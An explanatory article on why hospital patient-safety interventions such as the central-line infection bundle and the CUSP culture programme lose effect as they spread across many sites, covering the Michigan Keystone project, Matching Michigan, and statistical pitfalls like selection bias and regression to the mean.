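# Sustaining the effects of safety interventions as they are scaled across many sites

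## Patient-safety interventions and what it means to sustain them

Patient-safety interventions are organised changes in how hospital staff work. They aim to prevent harm, such as infections and drug errors, that comes from care rather than from the patient's illness. Most begin in one or a few hospitals, with outside funding, coaching and a research team to collect the data. If harm falls, health systems try to extend the intervention to many more sites, and eventually the funding and coaching end. The later sites often benefit less than the first ones did, and some sites lose the benefit they had.

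Organisations that use AI systems in their own work have a similar problem. A safeguard, such as having a clinician check the system's output, may work well at one site during a closely watched trial, then weaken as the organisation adds sites and the people who set it up move on.

Much of the hospital evidence concerns central-line infections, which hospitals already count and which have an agreed list of preventive practices.

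### Central lines, the bundle and the infection rate

A central line is a catheter whose tip lies in or near the heart, or in one of the large vessels close to it. Staff use it to give drugs and fluids, draw blood or monitor the circulation, but it also gives bacteria a route into the bloodstream. *Bloodstream Infection Event* (2026), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's manual for counting these infections, attributes a bloodstream infection to a central line if the line has been in place for more than two days and the infection did not start elsewhere in the body. According to the manual, about 18,100 of these line-related infections occur each year in US acute-care hospitals.

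CDC recommends many precautions. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, built a programme for intensive care units (ICUs) in Michigan around the five that promised the largest effect for the least difficulty. Staff were to:

- wash their hands;
- use full-barrier precautions while inserting the line (sterile gown, gloves, mask, cap and drapes);
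- clean the skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic;
- avoid the femoral site, in the groin, where possible;
- remove lines that the patient no longer needs.

A bundle is a short set of practices that staff carry out together every time. Four of these five apply when the line is inserted, while the fifth comes up every day the line stays in. The list varies slightly between versions, so two sites can both report doing "the five practices" and mean slightly different things. For example, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the federal agency that funded most of the Michigan project, publishes tools for other hospitals, and its *Guide* to them lists "maintaining a sterile field" as the fifth practice and treats removal as a separate daily question.

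Hospitals express the result as a rate:

infections ÷ central-line days × 1,000

Each day that a patient has a central line counts as one central-line day (or catheter day), however many lines the patient has. If an ICU counts 500 line days and 2 infections in a quarter, its rate is 2 ÷ 500 × 1,000, or 4.0 per 1,000 line days. With 3 infections the rate would be 6.0, and with none it would be zero. These numbers are realistic, since the median Michigan unit had 2 infections and 511 catheter days in the quarter before the programme began. A single unit's quarterly rate is therefore too unstable to show much, so researchers pool many units.

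Pooled figures can also mislead. A median of zero means that at least half of the units had no infections in that quarter, but the rest may have had several. AHRQ's *Learn About CUSP, Facilitator Notes* claims that the Michigan units have kept their rates at "zero percent". However, the three-year follow-up, *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010), reports a median of zero and a mean of 1.1.

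The rate also doesn't capture the full benefit of removing lines sooner, which is part of the bundle's purpose. If the hypothetical ICU does this and both its line days and its infections fall by half, the rate stays at 4.0 even though half as many patients fell ill. CDC's manual has a separate ratio for line use, line days divided by patient days. Comparisons across decades are also rough because definitions have changed. CDC's current rate excludes several kinds of case, including patients on heart-assist devices, while the definition printed in the 2006 study has no such exclusion.

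The infection rate is an outcome measure because it measures the harm the programme is supposed to prevent. A process measure shows whether staff followed the practice, for example the share of insertions in which they followed every checklist item. Process measures respond faster and do not depend on rare events, but they are accurate only if staff are observed accurately. AHRQ suggests that before a unit introduces its checklist, nurses spend two weeks recording what doctors do at insertions, without telling the doctors.

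### The checklist and the culture programme

The Michigan programme had a technical part and a part aimed at teamwork and culture. In the technical part, a stocked cart puts the chlorhexidine, gowns and drapes together at the bedside. Before the programme, a doctor might have had to collect these supplies from several places. A nurse watches the line's insertion and completes a checklist. The instructions on the checklist, AHRQ's *Appendix 5*, require an assistant who sees a deviation from a critical step to notify the operator immediately and stop the procedure, though AHRQ's guide makes an exception for emergencies. On daily rounds, someone asks whether the line can come out.

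This intervention requires more of staff than its equipment suggests. When Johns Hopkins Hospital introduced the checklist, nurses felt that policing doctors was not their job, and doctors expected to lose authority if nurses corrected them in front of others. The hospital told nurses to page the unit director, at any hour, if a doctor would not fix a violation. Without such backing, staff could easily end up just filling in the checklist afterwards.

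The second part was the Comprehensive Unit-based Safety Program (CUSP), which a Johns Hopkins team developed with AHRQ funding. CUSP is a general method and does not target a particular infection. *Implementation of the Comprehensive Unit-Based Safety Program*, an account of its use in four neonatal units in Pune, India, lists five steps: teach staff the science of safety, have them identify defects, partner with a senior executive, learn from the defects, and use teamwork tools. The "science of safety" is mostly the idea that harm depends on how work is organised as well as on who does it.

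Hospitals using CUSP find defects by asking everyone on the unit how the next patient might be harmed there and what could be done to reduce the risk. The answers need not concern infections. AHRQ's examples include unstable oxygen tanks on beds, for which hospitals repaired or replaced the holders, and look-alike drugs, which staff stored apart. CUSP requires nurses to speak up, doctors to accept correction, and the executive to keep taking part, by monthly conference call if necessary. Staff turnover is a persistent problem because trained people leave and their replacements have not had the training.

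How much each part of the Michigan project contributed is unknown. The units began with CUSP and a daily goals sheet, then added the line bundle and a pneumonia intervention over the following months. Pronovost and colleagues did not evaluate the components of the line intervention separately. AHRQ cites staff surveys in 71 Michigan units, in which the average safety-climate score rose from 42.5% to 52.2% between 2004 and 2006. It gives no figure for units outside the project, so the rise is weak evidence that CUSP changed the culture and weaker evidence that a change in culture prevented infections.

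### Four questions that studies run together

"The programme worked" can mean that the practice reduced harm where people first tried it, that it reduced harm at new sites, that staff kept doing it, or that the benefit lasted.

The second question is about spread, which means taking a practice from the sites that first tried it to many others. Greenhalgh and Papoutsi's *Spreading and scaling up innovation and improvement* distinguishes spread, which replicates the intervention, from scale-up, which builds the infrastructure to support it everywhere. A literature review, *The unpredictable journeys of spreading, sustaining and scaling healthcare innovations*, reports that other writers use the words interchangeably. The distinction matters little when asking whether a benefit survives the move to new sites.

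The last two questions are about sustainment, meaning continued use of the practice and continued benefit from it after the start-up period and its outside support have ended. *The dynamic sustainability framework* (Chambers, Glasgow and Stange, 2013) uses "sustainment" for continued use alone and "sustainability" for continued benefit. *Developing a comprehensive definition of sustainability* (Moore, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 209 publications on the subject and found a definition in 24. Seven of those 24 did not mention continued benefits, so a study can report that a programme was "sustained" without having checked whether patients were still better off.

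Fidelity is how closely a site carries out the practice as its designers intended, and it is relevant to all four questions. It varies by degree, and a site can have high fidelity to the checklist but very little to CUSP.

The four invented programmes below show how the answers can differ. Every site starts at 4.0 infections per 1,000 line days, and in the first year staff at every site follow the full bundle in about 90% of insertions.

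| Programme | Rate at first sites, year 1 | Rate at new sites, year 1 | Full bundle followed at first sites, year 3 | Rate at first sites, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 3.8 | 90% | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.6 | 40% | 3.7 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.7 | 92% | 3.6 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.6 | 35% | 1.4 |

Programme A lasted where it began but did not spread. Programme B spread well, but staff at the first sites then stopped following it and infections rose again. In Programme C, the practice continued, according to the records, but the benefit disappeared. Nurses may have been ticking boxes for steps that nobody took, or the unit may have begun to admit sicker patients. In Programme D, staff largely gave up the bundle, but the infection rate stayed low. The hospital may have found another way to prevent infections, or infections may have been falling everywhere for unrelated reasons.

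Studies seldom have data for every column. The 2010 Michigan follow-up measured infections for a further 18 months, but Pronovost and colleagues lacked the funding to check formally whether units kept up the activities meant to sustain the result, so they relied on informal reports that nearly all did. They also suggest that teams good at starting a practice may not be good at keeping it going, and that researchers should study the two separately, but they acknowledge that they have no data on this.

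### Study designs and the need for a comparison

A before-and-after study compares the same sites before and after a programme starts. Much of the evidence comes from such studies because they are inexpensive and every site can take part. One example is the Michigan study that reported a fall of up to 66%. This design can't separate the programme's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the same period.

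Rates of harm often change on their own. CDC reports that central-line infections in US hospitals fell by 10% from 2023 to 2024. If a hospital launched a programme between those years and went from 20 infections to 18, it would only have matched the national decline, yet in a before-and-after study the programme would appear to have prevented two infections. Researchers call this background change the secular trend, and they can detect it only by comparing results with sites outside the programme.

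A randomised trial assigns sites at random to get the programme or not. When a programme changes how a whole unit works, researchers usually randomise units or hospitals rather than patients. With enough sites, the two groups should be alike in other respects and share the same secular trend, so a difference between them is probably due to the programme. The Michigan team considered randomisation unworkable because every ICU wanted to receive the intervention and choose its own starting date.

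A stepped-wedge design partly overcomes that objection. Every site eventually gets the programme, but groups of sites start at staggered dates, ideally in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. England used a modified version for Matching Michigan, a national programme that recruited more than 200 ICUs in four stages. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that infections were falling as fast in the units still waiting as in those that had joined. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look like a clear success.

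The line-care practices had been government policy in English hospitals since 2007, two years before the programme began, so the waiting units had already been exposed to them. The comparison therefore tested what the programme added to existing efforts, not whether chlorhexidine and clean hands prevent infections.

### Three conditions that people credit with sustainment

When a programme does last, explanations tend to come back to executive sponsorship, measured feedback and local champions.

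An executive sponsor is a senior manager who takes responsibility for a site's safety work, reviews its data and finds resources for it. To join the Michigan project, a hospital needed a senior executive to sign a letter of commitment, and each ICU's team had to include an executive. Some of a sponsor's work is routine, such as getting supplies stocked. At the launch, 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. The project team wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 46 hospitals had it in the ICU.

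Measured feedback, or audit and feedback, means measuring what staff do or achieve and reporting it back to them, often compared with a target or their peers' results. The Michigan teams saw their infection counts monthly and their rates quarterly. AHRQ recommends a trend line on the wall and a banner showing how many weeks have passed since the last infection. AHRQ's *Appendix 9*, a list of traits of successful units, adds that unit leaders should present the figures to senior managers and the board, which links feedback to sponsorship.

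In interviews for the 2010 follow-up, ICU teams said the factors that had sustained their results included infection data they trusted, senior leaders who looked at the data and provided resources, a better safety culture, a firm belief that the infections were preventable, and a goal shared across the state. The researchers did not test any of these explanations.

Local champions are respected members of a site's own staff who promote the practice among their colleagues. The Michigan teams did not use the word in that list, but each ICU had to name at least one doctor and one nurse as team leaders, each able to give 20% of their effort to the project. The case for champions is that clinicians listen to their peers. A senior nurse in England told Dixon-Woods and colleagues that it has "huge impact" when another consultant (a senior hospital doctor) has already signed up to a change and carried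 it out.

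## Why effects shrink as sites are added

A safety practice may still be sound even if later hospitals benefit less from it than the first ones did. Sometimes the first result overstated the benefit, and sometimes later hospitals get a weaker version of the programme. Anyone planning a roll-out needs to know which has happened, because extra coaching can help only with the second problem.

### Striking pilots

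Health systems tend to expand pilots that showed large effects, and large measured effects are usually partly due to luck.

Suppose many teams pilot different safety programmes. The true effects average a 10% reduction in harm, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so some programmes do nothing and a few do very well. The pilots are small, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points. Each pilot then reports:

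measured effect = true effect + chance error

If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, the two variances add up. The true effects contribute 10² = 100 and the errors another 100, so the pilots' results have a variance of 200. Half of that variation reflects real differences between programmes, which means that on average half of the distance between a pilot's result and the overall mean is real. In general:

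expected true effect = m + (y − m) × s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here m is the mean true effect, s is the standard deviation of the true effects, y is the pilot's result and e is its standard error. The formula is exact if the true effects and the errors are both normally distributed. For a pilot that showed a 40% reduction, it gives a reduction of 10 + 30 × 0.5, or 25%.

Some uncertainty remains around that figure (a standard deviation of about 7 points), but the chance that the programme really cuts harm by 40% or more is only about 2%. If the same team repeated the pilot at the same size, it would see a 25% reduction on average and would match its first result about one time in nine. Larger pilots suffer less:

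| Standard error of the pilot | Share of the gap that is real | Expected true effect after a 40% result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 80% | 34% |
| 10 points | 50% | 25% |
| 20 points | 20% | 16% |

This can happen even if nobody does anything wrong. Across all the pilots the errors cancel out, and an intervention whose pilot showed no reduction has an expected true effect of 5%. But health systems do not spread that intervention, so the pilot results for the ones they do spread are mostly overestimates.

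The problem gets worse as more teams compete. In *The Science of Using Science*, Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019) build an economic model of what happens to experimental results at scale, and compare this bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. If ten teams test the same programme, with a true effect of 10% and standard errors of 10 points, the best of the ten results will average about 25%. They advise policymakers to demand more replication and to wait until the probability that a finding is true reaches at least 95%. That rule guards against programmes that have no effect, but it would not have helped much with the 40% pilot, which almost certainly has a real effect that is smaller than it appeared.

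In practice, a planner has to estimate m and s from similar programmes, and if only the successful ones were published, the estimate of m will be too high as well.

### Published trials and trials at scale

Researchers can rarely measure how much of a real gap comes from selection, because unsuccessful pilots go unreported. Government "nudge units" are an exception. A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that involves no ban or significant payment. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) draws on the records of every trial run by two of the largest units in the United States, one working with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. It compares 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with similar trials in academic journals.

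The average nudge raised take-up (of a vaccine or a savings plan, for example) by 8.7 percentage points in journal-published trials, compared with 1.4 points in trials run by government units. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference. Differences in the nudges explain most of the rest.

In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reported that the journal sample had 26 trials, with a typical treatment group of 484 people, against 10,006 in the government trials. A typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. If the true effect is 2 points, a trial that small will usually find nothing significant, and chance will have inflated any significant effect it does find. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials without a significant result were about one tenth as likely to be written up and published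 as trials with one. Correcting for this lowered the journal average from 8.7 points to 3.2, though with a standard error of 1.9. In 2020 they thought selective publication could account for the whole gap, but the 70% in the published article is the better figure to use.

The remaining 30% is closer to what people usually mean by a loss at scale. Academic teams often approached people in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails, which are cheaper and reach more people but seem to work less well.

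People with experience in nudge units were better at predicting this smaller effect. DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people, mostly researchers and practitioners, to predict the government units' average effect. The median prediction was 4 points overall and 1.95 points among nudge unit staff.

The 70% figure should not be applied to hospitals, because the government nudges were not exact repeats of the published ones and scaling them up meant posting a letter to more people. A hospital programme has to change how a whole unit works, which leaves much more that can go wrong after the pilot. But hospital pilots are also small, and people have the same reasons to publish the successful ones.

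### Sites chosen for bad recent figures

The same arithmetic applies to sites. If 100 identical ICUs each have a true rate of 4.0 infections per 1,000 line days and 500 line days a quarter, each should expect 2 infections a quarter. But if infections occur independently, about 14 of the 100 will have 4 or more by chance, and those 14 will report an average rate of about 9.1. If a health system enrols them in a programme because of that quarter, their average rate in the next one will be about 4.0 even if the programme does nothing, and a before-and-after study would show a 56% reduction.

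This is regression to the mean. Real ICUs differ in their true rates, so part of a high rate will persist. A longer baseline also reduces the regression. Over a full year, fewer than 1 in 100 of these units would show double their true rate.

Some infection programmes have deliberately recruited hospitals with high rates, which is sensible because those hospitals have the most to gain, but it can bias comparisons between waves. If the first wave included only hospitals with high recent rates and the second took all hospitals, the programme will look more effective in the first wave even if it worked equally well in both. If the high-rate hospitals join later, the bias favours the later wave. A comparison group removes this bias only if researchers choose it by the same rule.

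### Low baselines and background trends

Some later sites have little left to improve. Suppose the bundle cannot lower the infection rate below 0.8 per 1,000 line days. A unit that starts at 4.0 can cut its rate by 80%, while a unit that starts at 1.0 can cut it by only 20%. With 2,000 line days a year, the first unit avoids about six infections annually and the second avoids one every two and a half years. Researchers call this a floor effect. It lowers the average benefit as a programme reaches safer hospitals, even though staff there may be carrying out the bundle perfectly.

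Joining later also tends to shrink the effect. If infections are falling everywhere, hospitals that join five years later start from a lower rate, and many will already use parts of the bundle, as English ICUs did before Matching Michigan.

A falling trend also inflates the first study's estimate if that study had no comparison group. Suppose the rate in the first hospitals drops from 4.0 to 2.4, a 40% reduction, while the rate in hospitals outside the programme drops from 4.0 to 3.2 over the same period. The programme's effect is the reduction from 3.2 to 2.4, or 25%. If a later study with a comparison group reports 25%, the effect seems to have shrunk only because the trend is no longer included. This correction is in addition to the one for selection, so if the 40% pilot in the earlier example was a before-and-after study, its expected true effect is lower than 25%.

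A study that subtracts all the improvement seen in a comparison group may understate a programme's effect, because the programme may have caused some of that improvement. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite a preschool experiment in which untreated children gained more than half a standard deviation in cognitive test scores from having treated neighbours. Benefits could also spread between hospitals, because doctors and nurses change jobs, attend the same conferences and hear what other hospitals are doing.

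### Less willing sites and thinner support

All of the mechanisms so far could operate even if every site carried out the programme equally well. Usually they don't. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues split the change in benefit at scale into three parts, which in words are:

change in benefit = change in delivery quality and spillovers − extra responsiveness of the people studied − error in the original estimate

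The last term is the part of the pilot's result that was due to chance. The middle term arises because people who expect to benefit more are easier to recruit and less likely to drop out, so they are overrepresented in a trial even if the researchers don't intend to inflate their results. For example, researchers recruit more easily for trials of type 2 diabetes treatment than for trials of prevention, where the benefit is more remote. Researchers can also create this bias by selecting people who are likely to benefit more. Early studies found that fortified salt reduced anaemia and a later one found no effect, possibly because researchers had specifically recruited adolescent women for the early studies.

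The model describes individuals, but its reasoning also applies to hospitals. An ICU that volunteers for a pilot probably has a doctor or nurse who already wants the change. An ICU that joins because a ministry or head office told it to may have no such person, and may do little beyond submitting the forms.

Each site also gets less support as more are added. A team with 300 days of coaching a year can give 30 days to each of 10 hospitals but only 3 to each of 100. Hiring coaches in proportion to the number of hospitals may not be enough, since Al-Ubaydli and colleagues assume that a larger programme is harder to run well even when staff and materials grow at the same rate. Opposition is also harder to work around in a whole system than in one small experiment. Pilots often rely on unusually good and cheap labour, such as graduate students who believe in the project.

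A randomised experiment in Tennessee produced promising results with smaller school classes. When California reduced class sizes across the whole state, it had to hire many more teachers. The increase in teachers with neither experience nor full certification offset part of the benefit, particularly in schools with many disadvantaged pupils.

Tennessee's own follow-up failed for a simpler reason. The state gave money for smaller classes to its poorest districts, but the average class there shrank only from 26 pupils to 25, and test scores did not improve. This was a failure of fidelity, so we can't judge from it whether small classes work. A hospital makes the same mistake if it adopts the line-insertion checklist without giving nurses the authority to stop a doctor.

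A practice may also fit poorly at new sites because the pilot team usually designs it around its own shifts, supplies and record system. Elsewhere, the same step may take longer or fall to someone who is not there at night. Staff turnover also reduces the share of trained staff, which a unit may not notice because the checklist is still on the cart. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and nobody trains their replacements, only about half of the staff will have been trained after three years (0.8³ = 0.51).

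Suppose a health system spreads the intervention from the earlier example, which showed a 40% reduction in the pilot but has an expected true effect of 25%, to 100 similar hospitals. If 60 of them act on it and get the full benefit while 40 change nothing, the average reduction is 0.6 × 25%, or 15%. This is 25 percentage points below the pilot result. The pilot's overestimate accounts for 15 of those points, and the hospitals that changed nothing account for the other 10, which is the most that better support could recover.

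The average alone does not show what went wrong. An average reduction of 15% could mean that 60 of 100 hospitals achieved the full 25% reduction and 40 achieved none, or that all 100 achieved 60% of the benefit. In the second case, the health system should look for a step that is difficult everywhere instead of for 40 reluctant hospitals. Comparing the hospitals that carried out the intervention with those that did not may overstate its effect, because the hospitals that carried it out may be better run and might have improved anyway.

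Scale does not always make delivery worse. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues stress that the terms in their model can cancel out or even make a programme more worthwhile at scale. In one school behaviour programme, the cost per school fell as states built up their own training and coaching. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recommend keeping the original experts involved, but this may matter less for simple interventions. In the government nudge trials, those with direct academic involvement raised take-up by 1.0 point, and those run by the unit without academics raised it by 1.7. But writing a good letter requires much less continuing help than changing how an ICU inserts lines. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also say that researchers know little about how large each effect in the model is in practice.

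### Whether sites should adapt the programme

If a practice fits a new hospital badly, the hospital can change it. Researchers disagree about whether such changes threaten the practice's benefit or are the only way to preserve it.

Voltage drop is the loss of benefit when an intervention moves from study conditions to more varied, ordinary ones. Programme drift is the loss of benefit as sites depart from the original protocol over time. Both terms imply that the version researchers tested is the best one. On this view, developers should settle the design, write a manual and check that sites follow it. One American stop-smoking project, for example, gave local staff a manual of several hundred pages.

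Chambers and colleagues trace this approach to drug development and reject it for complex programmes. A drug has the same chemical composition in every hospital, but a programme depends on the people who deliver it and their other duties. Trials usually cover a narrow range of patients and places, so the version that did best in a trial may not be the best elsewhere. Chambers and colleagues also object that fidelity scores treat 100% adherence as ideal without evidence that it produces the best outcomes.

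Their alternative, the Dynamic Sustainability Framework, concerns the fit between the intervention, the setting that uses it, and the wider system of regulation, payment and competing services. The setting and the wider system keep changing, so an intervention that stays the same will gradually fit less well. Sites should therefore track outcomes and local conditions continually and adjust the intervention as they learn. Chambers and colleagues expect that benefits could then hold steady or even grow, and they compare this to software users expecting each release to improve on the last.

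The framework consists of seven proposed tenets, including that voltage drop is not inevitable and that adjusting a programme should work better than enforcing its first version. Chambers and colleagues think there is evidence for the tenets but recommend testing them explicitly.

The two sides disagree less than their terms suggest. Chambers and colleagues accept quality checks where people know which components are essential. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, who worry about drift, want developers to specify the "non-negotiables" before scaling and to explain to staff why the programme works, which would also help staff adapt it sensibly. Most people would agree that a hospital may let a technician complete the line checklist instead of a nurse, but may not drop the chlorhexidine. Changes between these extremes are harder to judge because few studies have tested components separately. The Michigan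 results, for instance, do not show whether a hospital could safely leave out the executive partner.

The software comparison also has a weakness, which is that a single ICU gets feedback much more slowly. A software company can release a change to thousands of users and know within days whether it helped. An ICU with two infections a quarter could make a harmful change and see no sign of it for a year or more. Learning from outcomes as the framework describes therefore requires either pooled data from many sites, which Chambers and colleagues do recommend, or process measures. Without either, a site may mistake drift from the original intervention for useful adaptation.

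### The Hospital at Home study

*The effect of adapting Hospital at Home to facilitate implementation and sustainment* (Siu, Zimbroff and colleagues, 2019) is one of the few studies to examine this question directly. Hospital at Home provides home treatment for patients who would otherwise need a hospital bed. Mount Sinai, a system of seven hospitals in New York City, started its version in November 2014. After a six-month pilot, the team tracked outcomes for nine quarters while the programme kept changing.

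The team kept the core of the model that earlier trials had tested, which included daily nurse visits, home visits from a doctor or nurse practitioner, and help at any hour. They list 16 adaptations around that core and give the starting quarter for most of them. At the start, they added 30 days of follow-up care. They then widened the list of eligible diagnoses and began taking palliative patients. Video calls replaced some home visits from the fourth quarter. New hospitals joined in the third, sixth and ninth quarters, and each needed its own intake procedure because local culture, insurers and unions differed. A partnership with community paramedics stopped when the partner company went bankrupt, and later resumed with another company.

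If departures from protocol destroy benefit, outcomes should have worsened as these changes accumulated. For the most part they did not:

| Outcome | Overall figure (295 patients) | Change per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 3.2 days | −0.007 days (p = 0.75) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 8.6% | odds ratio 1.00 (0.93 to 1.08) |
| Emergency visit within 30 days | 5.8% | odds ratio 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01) |
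| Highest patient rating | 68.8% | odds ratio 0.99 (0.93 to 1.05) |
| Transfer to hospital during treatment | 12.2% | odds ratio 1.09 (1.01 to 1.18) |

An odds ratio of 1.00 means no change from one quarter to the next, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Transfers to hospital are the exception. Their odds rose by 9% a quarter, which compounds to 1.09⁸ over the eight steps from the first quarter to the ninth, so the odds roughly doubled. Siu and colleagues say they expected this because they deliberately began with simpler patients and took more complex ones as the team gained experience. That is plausible, but voltage drop should also appear when patients become more varied, and the increase remained after they adjusted for age, self-rated health and other characteristics. Records on physical function were missing for 115 of the 295 patients, which limits how well any adjustment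 could work.

The flat results are also less certain than they look. A readmission rate of 8.6% among 295 patients is about 25 readmissions in nine quarters, or fewer than three a quarter. Compounded in the same way, the confidence interval for readmissions runs from nearly half the odds to nearly double, so the study could have missed a considerable decline. It also left out the 264 patients who received rehabilitation at home, because its outcome measures were designed for hospital stays. Home rehabilitation was one of the largest departures from the original model.

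These results count against the strong claim that any departure from protocol reduces benefit, since a programme with 16 adaptations showed no clear loss on four of five outcomes. They give weaker support to the Dynamic Sustainability Framework. No group of hospitals kept the original version, so the outcomes might have been just as good, or better, without the changes, and Siu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of any single adaptation. Conditions were also favourable, because the programme team made all of the changes, within one health system, and reviewed most outcomes every month. A hospital that drops a step without reporting it because the night shift is short-staffed has none of those safeguards.

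## Before-and-after studies of hospital collaboratives

Most of the evidence that a hospital safety programme can spread comes from collaboratives, in which many hospitals work on the same problem at the same time and share training, coaching and data. The Michigan project is the best known. Several larger US programmes built on its methods, and the later ones reported much smaller effects. Nearly all of these programmes compared hospitals only with their own earlier results, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline in effect is real.

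### The Michigan Keystone project

The Michigan project is usually called Keystone, after the safety centre of the state hospital association that ran it with the Johns Hopkins team. The organisers invited every hospital in Michigan with an ICU, and 103 units in 67 hospitals contributed data. Keystone required a letter from the executive, and required the executive, the unit's director and its nurse manager to join each team. The doctor and nurse leading each team each promised 20% of their time, which would add up to about 41 full-time posts across the 103 teams.

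Pronovost and colleagues followed the units for three years after each had introduced the line intervention:

| Months after implementation | ICUs reporting | Median rate | Mean rate | Adjusted rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 1 (reference) |
| 0–3 | 95 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.68 (0.53–0.88) |
| 10–12 | 95 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.48 (0.33–0.70) |
| 16–18 | 95 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.38 (0.26–0.56) |
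| 25–27 | 88 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.44 (0.34–0.57) |
| 34–36 | 85 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.34 (0.24–0.48) |

The rate ratio is the infection rate in that quarter divided by the baseline rate, adjusted for the hospital's size and teaching status. A ratio of 0.34 means the infection rate was 66% lower than at baseline.

The mean rates suggest a larger fall, of 86%, but a few extreme units inflated the baseline mean. Three quarters of the units had baseline rates of 4.8 or less, yet the mean was 7.7 and the standard deviation 28.9. A unit with one infection in five catheter days has a rate of 200, and one such unit among 55 would account for nearly half of the mean and most of the spread. Pronovost and colleagues say that the very high rates came mainly from units with few catheter days. Their main results barely changed when they left out quarters with fewer than 67 catheter days, so 66% is the better figure to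 use.

Only 55 of the 103 units supplied baseline data; 40 had already started the intervention during the baseline period, and 8 did not report. The later averages therefore include many units with unknown starting rates. To check whether this mattered, Pronovost and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 43 units that reported continuously from baseline to the end. In those units the rate fell by 13% a quarter for the first 18 months and then by less than 1% a quarter, much as in the full group. The interval for the later period runs from a 4% fall to a 5% rise per quarter. A 5% rise each quarter would raise the rate by about a third over 18 months, so the interval is consistent with some loss of benefit but not with a return to the old rates.

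Keystone had no control group, so this check can't show what would have happened without the programme. Dixon-Woods and colleagues nevertheless think later controlled research suggests the effects were probably real. One such study compared 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the surrounding region. Deaths in hospital fell in the Keystone hospitals relative to the others, but the declines in deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly between the two groups. Keystone also included an intervention against pneumonia, so even a clear difference in deaths would not show the effect of the line bundle alone.

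### What happened in Michigan after the first 18 months

When AHRQ's initial funding ended, the project team told the units to keep a team in place, teach the intervention to new staff, collect infection data every month and report the rates to the people who needed them. The units could also pay the hospital association a fee to continue working with the Johns Hopkins team on new projects unrelated to central lines. Thirteen units left because of the fee. They were more likely than the others to be in teaching hospitals (93% compared with 65%) but had similar infection rates before they left.

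The published results for months 19 to 36 exclude those 13 units. This is a serious gap, because those units could best have shown what happens when hospitals leave a collaborative. A hospital epidemiologist made the same point in a blog post, *The Keystone Project*, asking whether hospitals can keep infections down "without a project to drive practices". The 90 remaining units continued to attend periodic meetings. The meetings dealt with other safety problems, but Pronovost and colleagues acknowledge that attending them may have helped sustain the line work.

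Michigan hospitals also had a financial reason to continue. In the first year, the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan paid hospitals that submitted 90% of the required infection data. In later years, the payment depended on how the statewide infection rate compared with a CDC average. Such payments can encourage undercounting as well as prevention, although a single hospital could do little to change a statewide rate. Pronovost and colleagues could not say how much the payments influenced hospitals' decisions to stay. They also did not measure the effect of newer products, such as antiseptic-coated catheters and dressings, or of bathing patients with chlorhexidine.

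The low rates lasted beyond three years. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Sustaining reductions in central line-associated bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (2017), a summary of the ten-year follow-up, infections continued to decline from 2005 to 2013, and many hospitals got below 1 per 1,000 after the initial project ended. The Michigan team credits training in managing change and continuing support for the prevention work. It recommends that policymakers use these methods rather than rely on payment for performance, though Michigan also had performance payments.

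Keystone is therefore good evidence that a large group of hospitals can keep infection rates low for years. But support continued in some form, so it is weak evidence about what happens when support stops. It also cannot show which activities mattered, because nobody formally checked which ones the units kept up.

### The national central-line programme

AHRQ then paid for a national version, On the CUSP: Stop BSI (bloodstream infection). It aimed for no more than 1 infection per 1,000 line days. State hospital associations did much of the organising. According to AHRQ's *Report Organization*, the executive of each association signed a letter agreeing to assign a staff member to lead the work, recruit at least ten hospitals and meet the data requirements. States that joined later had significant trouble recruiting hospitals.

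Berenholtz, Lubomski and colleagues (2016), in *Eliminating Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infections*, analysed 1,071 adult ICUs in 44 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The mean infection rate fell from 1.96 to 1.15 by 16–18 months after implementation, and the adjusted rate ratio was 0.57 (0.50–0.65), a 43% reduction. Michigan's reduction at the same point was larger, at 62%, but the national programme had ten times as many units and began from a much lower rate.

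Infections fell gradually. AHRQ's *Adult ICUs*, which covers a slightly different set of 1,124 units, compares each quarter with the average for the 12 months before the programme. It gives a reduction of 7% in the first quarter, 21% in the second, 36% in the fourth and 41% in the sixth. Staff slowly learning a new way of working could explain that pattern, but so could a decline unrelated to the programme. The middle of the baseline year was about 22 months before the middle of the sixth quarter. If infections had been falling by 15% a year anyway (an invented figure), they would have dropped by about 26% in that time without any programme.

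AHRQ also reports that the share of units with no infections rose from 30% at baseline to 68% in the sixth quarter. These figures are probably not comparable, because the baseline covers a year and the later figure covers three months. The average unit had 3.3 infections in the baseline year. If infections occur independently, a unit with that average has about a 4% chance of having none in a year and a 44% chance of having none in a quarter, even if its care does not change.

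The programme was also supposed to improve safety culture. An interim report, *Eliminating CLABSI, A National Patient Safety Imperative*, found a 33% fall in infections after 10–12 months but little change in staff's survey answers about safety culture on their units. Either the survey missed a real improvement in culture, or infections fell without one. The second possibility would cast doubt on the CUSP designers' view that improving culture is part of how the programme reduces infections.

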